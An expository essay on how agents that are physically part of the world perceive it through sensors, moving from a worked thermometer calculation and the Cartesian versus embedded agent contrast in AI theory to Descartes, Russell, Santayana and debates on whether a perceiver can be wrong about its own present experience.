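# Perception by physical sensors: what an agent that is part of the world can know about it

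## The argument: a sensor is part of the world it measures

In perception by physical sensors, an agent (a person, an animal, a robot, a computer program with a camera) gets information about the world from devices whose physical state depends on what happens around them. Eyes, thermometers, microphones and radio telescopes are all such devices. Several fields study how much an agent can learn this way. Metrology, the science of measurement, deals with instruments and their errors. Physics limits how weak a signal an instrument can pick up. Philosophers have long asked whether perception gives knowledge at all, and computer scientists who design artificial agents have to decide how an agent's inputs relate to the world that produces them.

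A sensor and the agent that reads it are made of the same kind of matter as the thing being measured, and they obey the same laws. This fact bears on all of this work. Hardly anyone disputes it, but its implications for knowledge are less obvious.

### Terms and premises

A *sensor* is a physical device whose state comes to depend on some quantity in the world. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, similarly defines a sensor (entry *3.8 sensor*) as the part of a measuring system that the object or phenomenon being measured acts on directly, before any dial or display. Its examples include the coil of a platinum resistance thermometer, the float of a level gauge and the photocell of a spectrometer.

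A *record* is the physical state, in a sensor or a memory, from which an agent reads what it has observed, such as the height of a mercury column or a pattern of charge on a chip. *Calibration* lets the agent infer the measured quantity from the record. As JCGM defines it, someone first applies the instrument to measurement standards to establish how its indications relate to the standards' values, with uncertainties in both, and then uses that relation to turn later indications into results. The *environment* is the whole physical world in which an agent acts, including its own body and sensors. The agent's *surroundings* are everything in that world except its body and sensors.

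The argument then runs as follows.

1. An agent learns about the world only through its sensors.
2. A sensor reports only by changing its own physical state.
3. That change obeys the same laws as every other change in the world.
4. So each reading is an effect of the sensor and the object together.

The claim that an agent learns only through its sensors is best taken as a claim about what the agent finds out, since evolution or a designer may have given it knowledge that none of its own sensors delivered. The claim does cover what people learn from books and from each other, because the words reach them by eye and ear. Sensors also determine which distinctions a device can make in its environment, as Cariani (1998) pointed out in writing on organisms and robots. If two situations leave every sensor in the same state, the agent gets no new evidence that could tell them apart.

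A sensor can provide information without changing its state, as long as its state depends on the quantity it measures. When a smoke alarm stays silent all night, its owner learns that there was no fire, but only because smoke would have changed the alarm's state. If the battery is flat, she learns nothing from the silence, because the alarm would have stayed silent even if there had been smoke.

The premise about laws denies that measurement is a special kind of event with rules of its own. (Some interpretations of quantum mechanics do give it such a rule; classical examples avoid that dispute.) If measurement is an ordinary interaction, then its result depends on both parties, as the result of a collision depends on both cars. Write x for the quantity in the object, s for the state of the sensor before the two meet, and r for the reading. Then

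r = f(x, s),

where f stands for the physics that connects them. An agent that has only r cannot in general work back to x, because many different pairs of x and s give the same r. It also needs f and s, or at least some bounds on them.

*The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) makes the same point formally. It constructs a toy world of classical particles in which the observer is a physical system, its record is part of its physical state, and it learns only through interactions that correlate this record with the object. The record alone does not determine what the observer knows, because the inference also requires a description of the interaction and of the measuring system's possible initial states (its "ready state"). The paper treats this description as background information that need not appear in the record.

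Metrologists represent the same situation with a calibration diagram. As JCGM describes it, each indication corresponds to a set of possible values, so the relation between indications and results forms a strip instead of a line. The width of the strip at a given indication is the instrument's measurement uncertainty.

### A thermometer in a cup of hot water

A small calculation shows all of this at work. The numbers are an illustration. A thermometer with a heat capacity of 5 J/K (it takes 5 joules to warm it by one degree) has been lying on a table at 20 °C. Somebody puts it into 20 g of water at 80 °C, which has a heat capacity of 83.6 J/K. Heat flows from the water into the thermometer until both have the same temperature. If none escapes to the cup or the air, that temperature is the average of the two starting temperatures, weighted by heat capacity:

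T_final = (5 × 20 + 83.6 × 80) / (5 + 83.6) ≈ 76.6 °C.

The thermometer correctly shows 76.6 °C. The water is now at that temperature because the thermometer has drawn about 283 J out of it. The person wanted the temperature before the thermometer went in, which the reading does not directly give. Infraspection Institute's *What Do Thermometers Measure?* (2023), a practical note for people who measure temperatures professionally, states the general rule that contact thermometers report their own temperature.

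The original value is still recoverable. Rearranging the formula gives

T_water = T_final + (5 / 83.6) × (T_final − T_thermometer) ≈ 76.6 + 0.06 × 56.6 ≈ 80.0 °C.

The thermometer's starting temperature appears on the right-hand side, so only someone who knows it can make the correction. Someone who believes the thermometer started at 25 °C, an error of 5 K, calculates 79.7 °C, which is off by 0.3 K. The correction also depends on the heat capacities, and overstating the thermometer's by a tenth shifts the answer by about 0.3 K.

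The person could have learned the thermometer's starting temperature by reading it while it lay on the table, since a thermometer reports its own temperature. To use this second reading, she has to keep it in a notebook or in her head, as a physical record that can fade or be damaged. The mass of the water comes from a balance, and the heat capacities come from somebody's earlier experiments. Each correction depends on further measurements made with physical instruments.

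The same thermometer that cools the water in the cup by 3.4 degrees would cool a bath holding 150 kg of water at 80 °C by about half a thousandth of a degree, which nobody would bother to correct for. Much of the skill in designing instruments lies in making this disturbance small, and people who have good instruments can easily forget that the sensor changes what it measures.

### Cartesian and embedded agents

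Many theories of rational agents leave out the sensor. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the usual set-up as two separate computing machines, one for the agent and one for the environment. The environment machine computes the agent's sensory information, the agent machine computes its motor outputs, and the two exchange only these messages. An agent that is separate from its environment and connected to it by fixed input and output channels is called a *Cartesian agent*, after Descartes' division between mind and matter. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits the phrase "Cartesian dualist" in this sense to work that Orseau and Ring published in 2012. An *embedded agent*, by contrast, is made of the same kind of parts as its environment and is subject to the same laws.

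In the cup-of-water example, a Cartesian agent would receive the figure 76.6 as a symbol on its input channel. The world would contain no thermometer with a heat capacity, so no 283 J would be missing, and anything puzzling about the reading would have to be explained by the water.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the standard account of the contrast through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can see and act on only through the screen and controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. The world she is trying to understand contains her, so she must be smaller than it and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is also built from the same pieces as everything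 else.

Alexei has a precise mathematical counterpart in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every program q that could be generating its inputs, and it weighs possible futures with the sum

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here U is a universal computer, the a's are the agent's actions, the o's and r's are its observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is the length of the program, with shorter programs getting more weight. AIXI discards a program once its output disagrees with what the agent has observed. The observations are bare symbols, and no term represents the device that produced them or the machine that runs AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant add that AIXI is uncomputable while the environments it considers are computable, so the agent has more computational power than its world.

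"Embedded Agency" lists four features of an embedded agent. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of the environment. The paper describes these features as entangled and draws from them research problems that go well beyond perception, such as how an agent can choose between actions when its choice is itself a fact about the world. For perception, the lack of well-defined channels and the similarity of parts matter most. If the sensor is ordinary matter, somebody has chosen where to draw the line between "input" and "other things that happen to the agent", and physical processes can cross that line anywhere.

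Arbital's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two examples of the world affecting an agent other than through its senses. In the first, an agent eats a psychedelic mushroom. It senses the taste, but the drug also alters the process that interprets its senses, possibly without any sensor registering the change. In the second, an agent drops an anvil on its own head, which destroys the machinery that receives and interprets sense data. The Cartesian picture has no place for either event, because in it the universe can only affect an agent by sending it data in the expected format. In AIXI's sum, for instance, each program that counts supplies an observation at every step up to m, so none of them describes a world in which the observations stop because the agent is gone. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same blind spot in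 how AIXI treats its own actions. AIXI adapts its actions to what it perceives, but it treats its policy as fixed, with nothing in the environment able to overwrite it.

A defender of the Cartesian model can reply that every theory idealises, and that the bath example shows how little error this idealisation may introduce. Demski and Garrabrant accept the general point. They are happy to learn from models that nobody could run, so they don't object to AIXI on that ground. They object that the model leaves out the very thing they want to understand. The thermometer examples partly support both sides. When the sensor is sturdy, well understood and small relative to its object, treating its output as a plain message is nearly right, and in the cup a correction fixes the error. But no small correction term can account for a blow to the head.

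*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025) defines an agent as embodied when its sensors, policy and actuators are a subset of the environment's state, and allows embodiment to come in degrees. A simulated agent might have to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, while nothing in the simulation can change the rest of its design. Living organisms are the most embodied, because the physical world can change any part of them.

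### What follows from the premises

Combined with ordinary physics, the premises have five consequences, which need separate treatment because an instrument can do well on one and badly on another. The first is noise. A sensor's own parts move randomly, so its output varies even when the object stays the same. The second is disturbance. When an object changes a sensor, the interaction generally changes the object too, as the thermometer cooled the water. The third is incompleteness. An agent that is one part of the world has less capacity than the whole. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes this exact by simulating the agent inside its environment. The fourth is interpretation. A reading tells an agent about an object only in combination with some belief about how the object and the sensor produced it. The fifth is exposure.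 The sensor is within reach of the world it measures, so the world can also break it, or alter it without leaving any sign in the readings.

The premises do not imply scepticism, the view that an agent can know little or nothing about the world outside it. They establish only that a reading depends on the sensor as well as on the object. A sceptic would also have to show that the reading does not depend on the object at all, or that the agent can never separate the two contributions. The cup of water is a counterexample to both claims. Suppose the person knows the heat capacities, but knows only that the thermometer was somewhere between 0 and 100 °C before it went into the water. From the reading of 76.6 °C, the person can still infer that the water was then between 75.2 and 81.2 °C.

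The formal results support the same conclusion. In the model of Gonda and colleagues, many observers face strict limits on what they can learn, but some face none. An observer whose record comprises its complete physical state can determine the exact state an object had before they interacted. The model assumes that these observers already know the interaction, and a sceptic will ask how they acquired that knowledge. That is a fair question, but it needs a separate argument, such as Descartes' doubt about everything except his own mind. John Haugeland holds in *Mind embodied and embedded* that the idea of a self existing intact with nothing else in the universe made sense only once Descartes had set up the mental as an independent domain, and an embedded agent has no such domain.

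## Descartes on what a perceiver can be certain of

René Descartes (1596–1650), the French philosopher and mathematician, came close to the view people often credit to him, that a perceiver can be certain only of its present perception, but this was not his final position. He also gave a physical account of the senses in which a nerve behaves much like any other sensor.

In *Meditations* (1641; Ian Johnston's English translation, 2012), Descartes writes in the first person, as someone who spends several days thinking alone. He has noticed that he accepted many false beliefs when he was young and built others on them, and he wants something firm enough to support the sciences. He therefore decides to withhold assent from any belief he finds some reason to doubt, just as he would if he knew it to be false. He doesn't need to examine his beliefs one at a time, because a reason to doubt the source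 of a whole class of beliefs is enough for him to withhold assent from all of them.

The rule applies only to theory. Descartes elsewhere gave the example of a man who starves because he isn't certain that his food is free of poison, and he thought people would rightly call such a man insane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* cites the example against critics who accuse him of pretending to have doubts that nobody has.

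### What the doubts leave standing

Most of what Descartes believed had come to him through the senses. The senses sometimes mislead people about things that are tiny or far away, as when a square tower looks round from a distance. But these errors gave him no reason to doubt many other beliefs, such as that he was sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a piece of paper.

Dreams give Descartes a reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire with a paper in his hands. He has often been convinced of exactly these things while lying undressed in bed, and he finds no sure sign that distinguishes waking from sleep. But he reasons that dreams must get their ingredients from somewhere, just as a painter who invents a siren still has to use real colours and the limbs of real animals. He therefore still accepts shape, quantity, place and time for the moment. He also still accepts arithmetic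 and geometry, because two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two arguments in these passages. The first is that any particular experience might be a dream. The second, which many commentators do not see in the text, is that all experiences might be dreams of a sort, because a person has access to an experience but not to the process that produced it. If nothing outside him causes his dreams, he needs a reason to think that something outside him causes his waking experiences. The second argument raises the more serious doubt, since it applies even to someone who is awake. Critics have replied that nobody could know that dreams resemble waking life without first being able to tell them apart. But Descartes only needs to compare the experiences he takes for waking ones with those he takes for dreams, which he can do without being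 sure that he has ever sorted them correctly.

Only the last of Descartes's doubts extends to mathematics. An all-powerful God could have arranged that there is no earth and no sky while everything still appears as it does now. He could also have made Descartes go wrong every time he adds two and three. An atheist faces the same doubt, because the less powerful the cause of his existence, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he errs all the time. Descartes introduces the malicious demon only after completing this argument. Old opinions come back by habit, so he imagines a demon deceiving him to keep the doubt in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the demon as one of several stories that raise the same worry, that human minds may be defective. Similarly, someone who learns that a calculator is faulty has reason to doubt all its results without checking any particular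 sum.

In terms of the formula r = f(x, s), the deceiver produces the same reading r when there is no quantity x. Descartes offers no evidence that this is happening and claims only that he can't rule it out. Under his rule, that is enough reason to doubt the reading, but an engineer deciding whether to trust a gauge would need much stronger grounds to doubt it.

### "I am, I exist"

On the second day Descartes looks for a single fixed point, as Archimedes asked for one from which to move the earth. He supposes that he has no senses and no body, and that there is no world. If he has persuaded himself of this, then he existed while he was doing so. If a deceiver is at work on him, then there must be someone for it to deceive. He concludes that the statement "I am, I exist" is necessarily true every time he says it or thinks it. (The better-known wording, "I think, therefore I am", is not in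 the *Meditations*.)

Descartes concludes that he can be certain of his existence only while he is thinking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he cannot prove that he existed last Tuesday by remembering that he was thinking then, since he may only be dreaming about that occasion. He also cannot infer that he exists from "I am walking", because he may have no legs, but he can infer it from "I seem to be walking".

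The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, following the eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg, objected that Descartes should have claimed only that there are thoughts, not that there is an "I" who has them. One answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that experience includes a point of view. I experience a pain as mine, and "I" need not refer to anything beyond that point of view. This answer seems fair, but it establishes very little about the "I", not even that it lasts from one thought to the next. Descartes admits at this stage that he doesn't understand what this "I" is.

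Descartes then says that a thinking thing doubts, understands, affirms, denies, wills, imagines and perceives. He includes perceiving, even though he has just supposed that he has no eyes, because he separates seeing from seeming to see. He may be asleep, and so see no light and feel no heat, but he certainly seems to see, to hear and to grow warm, "and this cannot be false". He adds that sense perception, strictly speaking, is this seeming, so perception in this sense is a kind of thinking.

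In the Third Meditation, Descartes argues that an idea considered on its own cannot be false, because a person who imagines a chimera (a monster from Greek myth) really is imagining it, just as a person who imagines a goat is. Judgements can be false, and the most common error is to judge that an idea resembles something outside the mind. When Descartes looks out of his window, he would normally say that he sees people crossing the street, but he sees only hats and coats, which could be covering automatons, and judges that there are people underneath. Similarly, someone with a thermometer in a cup of water may be wrong about the water, the thermometer and the cup. On Descartes' view she can't be wrong that she seems to see the figure 76.6, though later philosophers have disputed this.

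### Attention, memory and God

"I exist" seemed certain to Descartes simply because he perceived it clearly and distinctly, so he proposed a general rule that whatever he perceives very clearly and distinctly is true. In his later *Principles*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls a perception clear when it is present and accessible to an attentive mind, and distinct when it is also so sharply separated from all other perceptions that it contains only what is clear. Simple sums and geometrical proofs meet this standard, but sensations of heat and colour do not.

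The deceiver immediately casts doubt on the rule. While Descartes attends to the sum of two and three, he can't help believing that it is five. But when he thinks about what an all-powerful God could do, he has to admit that such a God could make him go wrong even there. The Fifth Meditation gives a longer example. While Descartes follows the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, he can't disbelieve it. Later he remembers only that he once saw it clearly. He also remembers giving up many beliefs he once took to be certain, and he can't rule out that this is another of them. Nobody can keep their mind on one proof forever, so without some further guarantee Descartes would have only changeable opinions.

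After Descartes finishes a proof, he has a memory of having proved something, and that memory could be the same whether the proof was good or bad. This is a problem about records, though he doesn't describe it that way.

To get his guarantee, Descartes tries to prove that God exists and does not deceive. He argues that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, and the cause of an idea at least as much as the idea represents. He has an idea of an infinite and perfect being. Since he is finite and imperfect, he could not have produced it, so it must come from God. The Fifth Meditation adds a shorter argument, that existence belongs to the nature of a perfect being just as surely as a triangle's angle sum belongs to the nature of a triangle. A perfect being would not deceive anyone, he argues, because deception always comes from some defect.

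The Fourth Meditation attributes human error to the will, which is free to accept what the understanding has not clearly grasped. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction of the argument, the will cannot help accepting a clear and distinct perception, so if such a perception were false, God would be at fault. This lets Descartes trust old proofs as long as he remembers that he once perceived them clearly and distinctly.

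Antoine Arnauld, a theologian who commented on the manuscript, objected that the reasoning seems circular. Descartes proves God's existence from premises that he perceives clearly and distinctly, then uses God's honesty to prove that what he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. If he can rely on the premises only because this conclusion is true, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

The main reply depends on the difference between attending to the premises and remembering them. On this reading, Descartes accepts the premises because he can't help it while he attends to them, not because of the rule, and he needs the guarantee only for afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that specialists generally reject the charge of plain circularity, although teachers of philosophy still repeat it. Some of these specialists prefer a different defence, that a few truths,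 including the premises about God, were never open to doubt. They then have to explain why the deceiver can cast doubt on "two and three make five" but not on a much more contestable principle about causes and degrees of reality.

One difficulty for the reply from attention is that once Descartes stops thinking about his proof of God, he only remembers finding it convincing, so the old doubt applies to it. The philosopher Michael Ayers asks what such a momentary triumph over scepticism is worth. Newman and Nelson, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answer that with enough practice God's existence becomes as obvious as the fact that two is even. A person in that state could no longer make sense of the idea of a deceiving creator, and so could not raise the doubt. Descartes told his readers to spend a great deal of time contemplating the idea of God, and he expected this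 result.

That is probably the best defence of the text, but it depends entirely on what a reader finds obvious. Someone who contemplates the idea of God at length and still doubts that God exists gets no guarantee. Even a convinced reader gets a belief that is unshakeable but not necessarily true. In his replies to critics, Descartes asked why it should bother anyone that such a belief might appear false to God or an angel, when the person who holds it doesn't suspect this at all.

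### Is only present perception certain?

"Only present perception is certain" is a close summary of the Second Meditation. Descartes is certain of how things appear to him, not of what is there, and only for as long as he is having the thought. But the summary leaves out his certainty that he exists. It also suggests that he is talking about the senses, when he is just as sure of a sum he is attending to as of the warmth he seems to feel. He trusts his understanding more than his senses. When he holds a piece of fresh wax near the fire, it loses its scent, colour, shape and hardness, yet he still judges it to be the same wax. He concludes that he knows what the wax is through his mind, not his senses.

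By the end of the Meditations, Descartes believes that he can trust memory and mathematics again, and in the Sixth Meditation he argues that the material world exists. Sensations come to him without his cooperation, and often against his will. In the Third Meditation he thought that this proved nothing, because dreams come in the same way and some unknown faculty of his own might produce both. He now rules out that faculty because it would have to work without any thought, and his mind is purely a thing that thinks. So something else produces his sensations. God has given him a strong tendency to believe that bodies do, and no way of finding out if they don't. Only a deceiver would do that, and God is not a deceiver, so Descartes concludes that bodies exist.

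Descartes recovers only part of the common-sense view of bodies. Nothing in a fire need resemble the heat he feels, just as nothing in it resembles pain. Different sensations correspond to differences in bodies, but he relies only on what he clearly understands about those bodies, such as their extension and shape. The proof does not establish that he has the body he thinks he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he has not proved at this point that he is awake, so his mind might be attached to a brain in a vat.

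Descartes takes up the question of how to tell waking from dreaming on the last page of the Meditations. Memory links the events of waking life to one another, but it does not link dreams in this way. If he can see where a thing came from and connect it with the rest of his life, and if his senses, memory and understanding all examine it without contradiction, he may be sure of it. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes objected that somebody could dream the connections too. Descartes replied that a dreamer can't really connect his dream with past events, though he may dream that he does. He seems to concede that a person can believe the test has succeeded when it has failed. He ultimately relies on God here too, and he grants that people seldom have time for such a careful check.

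So Descartes's recovery of certainty depends on his proofs of God, which many readers who accept his doubts will reject. Those readers can be certain only of their present appearances and thoughts, and of whatever they can prove while keeping their attention on the proof. "Only present perception is certain" describes their position better than his. The claim is also only about certainty, which people don't require for most of what they ordinarily call knowledge. Even while doubting his old opinions, Descartes calls them "very probable" and says that it is much more reasonable to believe them than to deny them.

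### Nerves as cords

Descartes also held the physical half of the argument, that a reading depends on the sensor as well as on the object. In the Sixth Meditation he asks the reader to imagine a taut rope with four points, A, B, C and D. Pulling the far end, D, moves A, but pulling B or C can move A in exactly the same way while D stays still. Descartes thought that nerves run like such cords from the foot through the leg, back and neck to the brain. An injury to the foot pulls them and produces a motion in the brain, and the mind feels pain in the foot. If something pulls the nerves halfway up instead, the motion in the brain is the same, so the mind feels the same pain even though the foot is uninjured.

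Descartes had heard that people who had lost an arm or a leg sometimes still felt pain in it, and earlier in the Sixth Meditation he gives this as a reason to distrust even inner sensations. His comparison of a nerve to a cord explains how this could happen, since the remaining part of the nerve can still move the brain in the old way. Nerves actually carry electrical and chemical signals and do not tug on the brain, but his argument still holds because the brain receives only what arrives at its own end of the nerve.

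Descartes also explains why the pain seems to be in the foot rather than elsewhere along the nerve. Each motion in the brain can produce only one sensation, and an injured foot causes the motion that produces this pain more often than anything further up the nerve does. The arrangement therefore protects the body as well as any fixed arrangement could. In measurement terms, the nerve is calibrated for the most common cause and gives a wrong result for the rare ones. He makes a similar point about patients with dropsy, a swelling of the body with fluid, whose dry throats make them thirsty when drinking will harm them. He compares their bodies to a badly made clock, which obeys the laws of nature just as accurately as a good one.

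Descartes used the same physiology to explain dreams. In his *Optics*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that the soul sees only by means of the brain. On this account, vapours in a sleeper's brain act like a pull on the cord very near the brain. They can arrange the brain's parts just as a visible object would have, and the sleeper then seems to see the object.

In *Descartes on Mindless Animals* (2000), Gaukroger argues that Descartes explained perception by mechanical processes alone, both in animals and in people when the intellect is not at work. Descartes held that matter was inert and that no "sensitive soul" guided it from inside. He modelled these processes on the hydraulic statues and fountains of his day. On Gaukroger's reading, an animal could react to light and have some representation of what lay in front of it, but only a being with a mind could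 ask whether the representation was accurate.

Descartes thus treated the whole chain from the object to the brain as ordinary physics and exempted only the mind that receives the result. He therefore separated the perceiver from the physical world less completely than the Cartesian agent model does. A Cartesian agent is like a sailor who looks over his ship and notices that something has broken. Descartes denied that a person is related to their body in this way, because an injured person feels pain rather than just observing the damage. He concluded that mind and body are mixed together, but he never explained how something without any physical properties could mix with a body. An embedded agent needs no such explanation, because it is entirely physical.

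### Doubting the past and the self

Bertrand Russell took doubt about memory further than Descartes did. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he pointed out that a memory occurs in the present, and that no earlier event logically has to correspond to it. The world could therefore have come into being five minutes ago, exactly as it then was, with a population that "remembered" a past that never took place.

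Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago requires neither a deceiver nor a dream. The hands, the fire and the paper can all be real, and so can a notebook entry recording that a thermometer read 20 °C before it went into the water. But if the entry appears to be ten minutes old, then on this hypothesis nobody wrote it, and the water never had the temperature of 80.0 °C that the notebook's owner calculates from it.

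Russell proves that no collection of present records logically guarantees that anything happened before it. More records don't help, because in the world he imagines, old letters, fossils and other people's memories would all have appeared together. He does not prove that the past is unreal, or even that this is at all likely, and he regarded the hypothesis as tenable but uninteresting. It predicts the same present evidence as an ordinary past does, so this evidence can't count in its favour either. It also includes no physical process that would create such a world, whereas the Boltzmann brains of modern cosmology are observers that random fluctuations would assemble with false memories already in place.

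In *Scepticism and Animal Faith* (1923), the philosopher George Santayana argued that most solipsists, who believe that only they themselves exist, are inconsistent. They give up the outside world but still believe in their own past, their expected future and a self that has the experiences. None of these is present in the experience of a moment, so a consistent sceptic has to give them up too. Santayana called the resulting position solipsism of the present moment. He also doubted Descartes' "I am", because only a colour, a sound or some other quality appears at a given moment, and the belief that somebody exists to whom it appears is an addition.

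The position is consistent, and no experience can refute it, because a later experience would refute it only for someone who trusted their memory of the earlier one. But anyone who reaches the position by argument also relies on memory, which it rejects, because they have to remember the first steps when they get to the last. Santayana shows that what is given at one moment does not establish a lasting world or a lasting self. He doesn't show that there is no lasting world, nor did he believe that. He thought that people and other animals act from the start on what he called animal faith, a trust in surrounding things that comes before any reasons for it and that every sceptic still relies on to find food.

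## Whether a perceiver can be wrong about its own present reading

If the mind is physical, which Descartes denied, then a person's belief that she seems to see 76.6 on a thermometer is a state of her brain, produced by a process that might fail.

Philosophers call a belief *incorrigible* if the person who holds it cannot be wrong about it. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "infallible" for this and notes that the terminology is messy.) As Jackson (1973) states the thesis in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, if someone believes at a certain time that he is in pain at that time, it follows logically that he is. The converse, that whoever is in pain believes he is, is a separate claim. A footballer who notices only after the match that his ankle hurts may be a counterexample to the converse, but not to incorrigibility, because during the match he had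 no false belief about his ankle.

### The state and the belief about it

David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who thought that the mind is the brain, attacked incorrigibility in a 1963 paper. He argued that becoming aware of a pain is distinct from the pain itself. He then applied David Hume's principle that if two things are distinct, we can always conceive of one existing without the other, and concluded that someone could sincerely believe he was in pain when he wasn't. Armstrong later compared introspection to a mechanism that scans its own states. The scanner has to be distinct from what it scans, and he saw no reason why this shouldn't be true of minds too.

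Jackson replies that two things can be distinct and still logically connected. A husband is not the same person as his wife, yet "I am a husband" entails "I have a wife". In the same way, the belief that one is in pain might be distinct from the pain and still never occur without it.

The example is weaker than it looks. The man could have existed without the woman he married, though he would not then have been her husband. Similarly, the brain state that makes a person say "I'm in pain" and take an aspirin could presumably occur without any pain. A defender of incorrigibility can reply that, without pain, this state would not count as a belief that one is in pain. That saves the thesis, but the person still can't tell from the inside whether her state counts as such a belief.

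Jackson also considers a case in which neurologists have linked the belief that one is in pain to brain state B1, and pain itself to brain state B2, and then find a patient in B1 but not in B2. He answers that they would have strong evidence that the patient has the belief and strong evidence that the patient is not in pain, but that this would not show that the belief fails to entail the pain. Similarly, a brilliant and cautious mathematician might assert one theorem and deny another that follows from it. Jackson is right about the logic, and he claimed only that nobody had yet refuted incorrigibility. But if B1 and B2 are states of different pieces of matter, joined by a process that takes time, a physical perceiver needs some reason to think that the process never fails.

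### A register and a report

For example, a digital thermometer might keep its latest reading, 77, in a register, a small piece of memory that holds eight bits, as the binary number 01001101. A reading circuit copies the bits out of the register, and a storage circuit writes the report "the register now holds 77" into memory.

Suppose the bit worth 64 flips from 1 to 0.

- If it flips in the reading circuit, the report says 13 while the register holds 77.
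- If it flips in storage, the reading circuit delivers 77 correctly, but the report again says 13.
- If it flips in the register just after the circuit has read it, the report says 77 and the register holds 13. The report was true of the moment of reading and is false of the present.
- If it flips in the register before the circuit reads it, the report says 13, and so does the register. The machine is wrong about the temperature but right about its own reading.

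Descartes had the last of these cases in mind when he distinguished seeing from seeming to see. He did not allow for the other three, in which the perceiver misjudges how things seem to it.

Armstrong pointed out that it takes a moment to say "I am in pain now", so by the end of the sentence the speaker relies on memory for how it began. Jackson answers that incorrigibility concerns what a person believes, not the sentence that expresses it, and that a proposition has no duration. But the register shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on speech, since any report that one physical part makes about another arrives slightly after the state it describes.

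Engineers reduce such errors with error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that a circuit can detect and repair a flip. The simplest code keeps three copies of every bit and takes a majority vote. If each bit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping at each of the three places, a report depends on 24 such chances and is false about once in 400 times. With three copies at each place, two copies of the same bit have to flip before the vote goes wrong. The probability for each bit at each place falls to about 3 × (1/10,000)², and false reports to about one in 1.4 million. More copies lower the rate further, but no finite number brings it to zero. The calculation also assumes that the voting circuit never fails and that the copies fail independently. (Some proofs show that no observer can fully measure itself, but this example doesn't need them, because it concerns a single byte.)

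### Sensations and reasons

Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher, raised a difficulty that would remain even if every copy were perfect. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, discusses "the given", the idea that knowledge of the world rests on a foundation that nobody has to infer from anything else. Sensations looked like good candidates for that foundation. Sellars found that the philosophers who held this view were drawn to three claims that cannot all be true:

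1. A person who senses a red patch thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
2. Nobody has to learn how to sense.
3. Everybody has to learn how to know that something is thus and so, because this requires concepts.

If sensing is knowing, and sensing needs no learning, then some knowledge of this kind needs no learning, which contradicts the third claim. Sellars rejected the first claim. On this view, a bare sensation is something that happens to a person, like a sunburn. It can cause a belief, but it has no content that could be true or false, so it cannot be a reason for the belief.

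The register's eight bits don't determine what they stand for either. The pattern 01001101 stands for 77 only under a convention that gives each bit a value. In the code that computers use for text, it stands for the letter M.

Experience can still justify beliefs. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called “Empiricism and the philosophy of mind”?*, points out that Sellars was criticizing traditional empiricism, which holds that experience gives knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge. Sellars had a different account of experience. On this reading, a person can know by looking that something seems red to her, but only because she already knows many other things, including what red things look like and when to trust her eyes.

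### Judgements that contain the experience

The best reply to both Armstrong and Sellars denies that the experience and the judgement are always separate. Sydney Shoemaker, one of Armstrong's keenest critics according to *Introspection and Distinctness*, held that introspective beliefs are not distinct from the states they are about. David Chalmers developed a narrower version in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. A person who attends to the colour quality of her present experience can form a concept that contains that quality. When she uses the concept to judge that her experience has the quality, the judgement contains what makes it true. Such a judgement cannot be false, because if the quality had been different, the concept would have been different too.

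Gertler (2012), in *Renewed Acquaintance*, defends a similar position, that people know some qualities of their experience by direct acquaintance. A person's judgement about such a quality is tied to the fact that makes it true without any causal chain in between, and its justification depends only on what the person is conscious of at that moment. This also partly answers Sellars, because the experience is part of the belief and so doesn't have to support it from outside, as a premise supports a conclusion.

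Judgements that can't be wrong in this way convey very little, as an example Jackson uses to defend incorrigibility shows. Someone with a red after-image holds up a chart of numbered shades and decides that the image matches red 6. Jackson concedes that she can be wrong about the match, but argues that this doesn't show she is wrong about the colour of the image. The same defence applies to every comparison. She may be wrong that the image has the colour people call red, or that it is the colour she saw yesterday. The only judgement left that can't be wrong is that the image looks this way, and she can't tell anyone which way that is without making a comparison that could be mistaken. She is like the man Wittgenstein imagined, who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it, without comparing his height to anything else.

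Chalmers would object to the comparison with the man's hand, because "this quality, whatever it is" would be trivially true of any experience, whereas his concept differs according to whether the experience is of red or of green. That distinction is fair, and it makes the judgement more than a tautology. It doesn't make the judgement more useful, since anything she infers from it, says about it or remembers of it will need a further step. An engineer could likewise eliminate copying errors by letting the register serve as its own report, but then nothing would state what the register contains. As soon as another circuit uses the value, for example to decide whether it exceeds 50, that process can fail.

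### Slowly ceasing to feel cold

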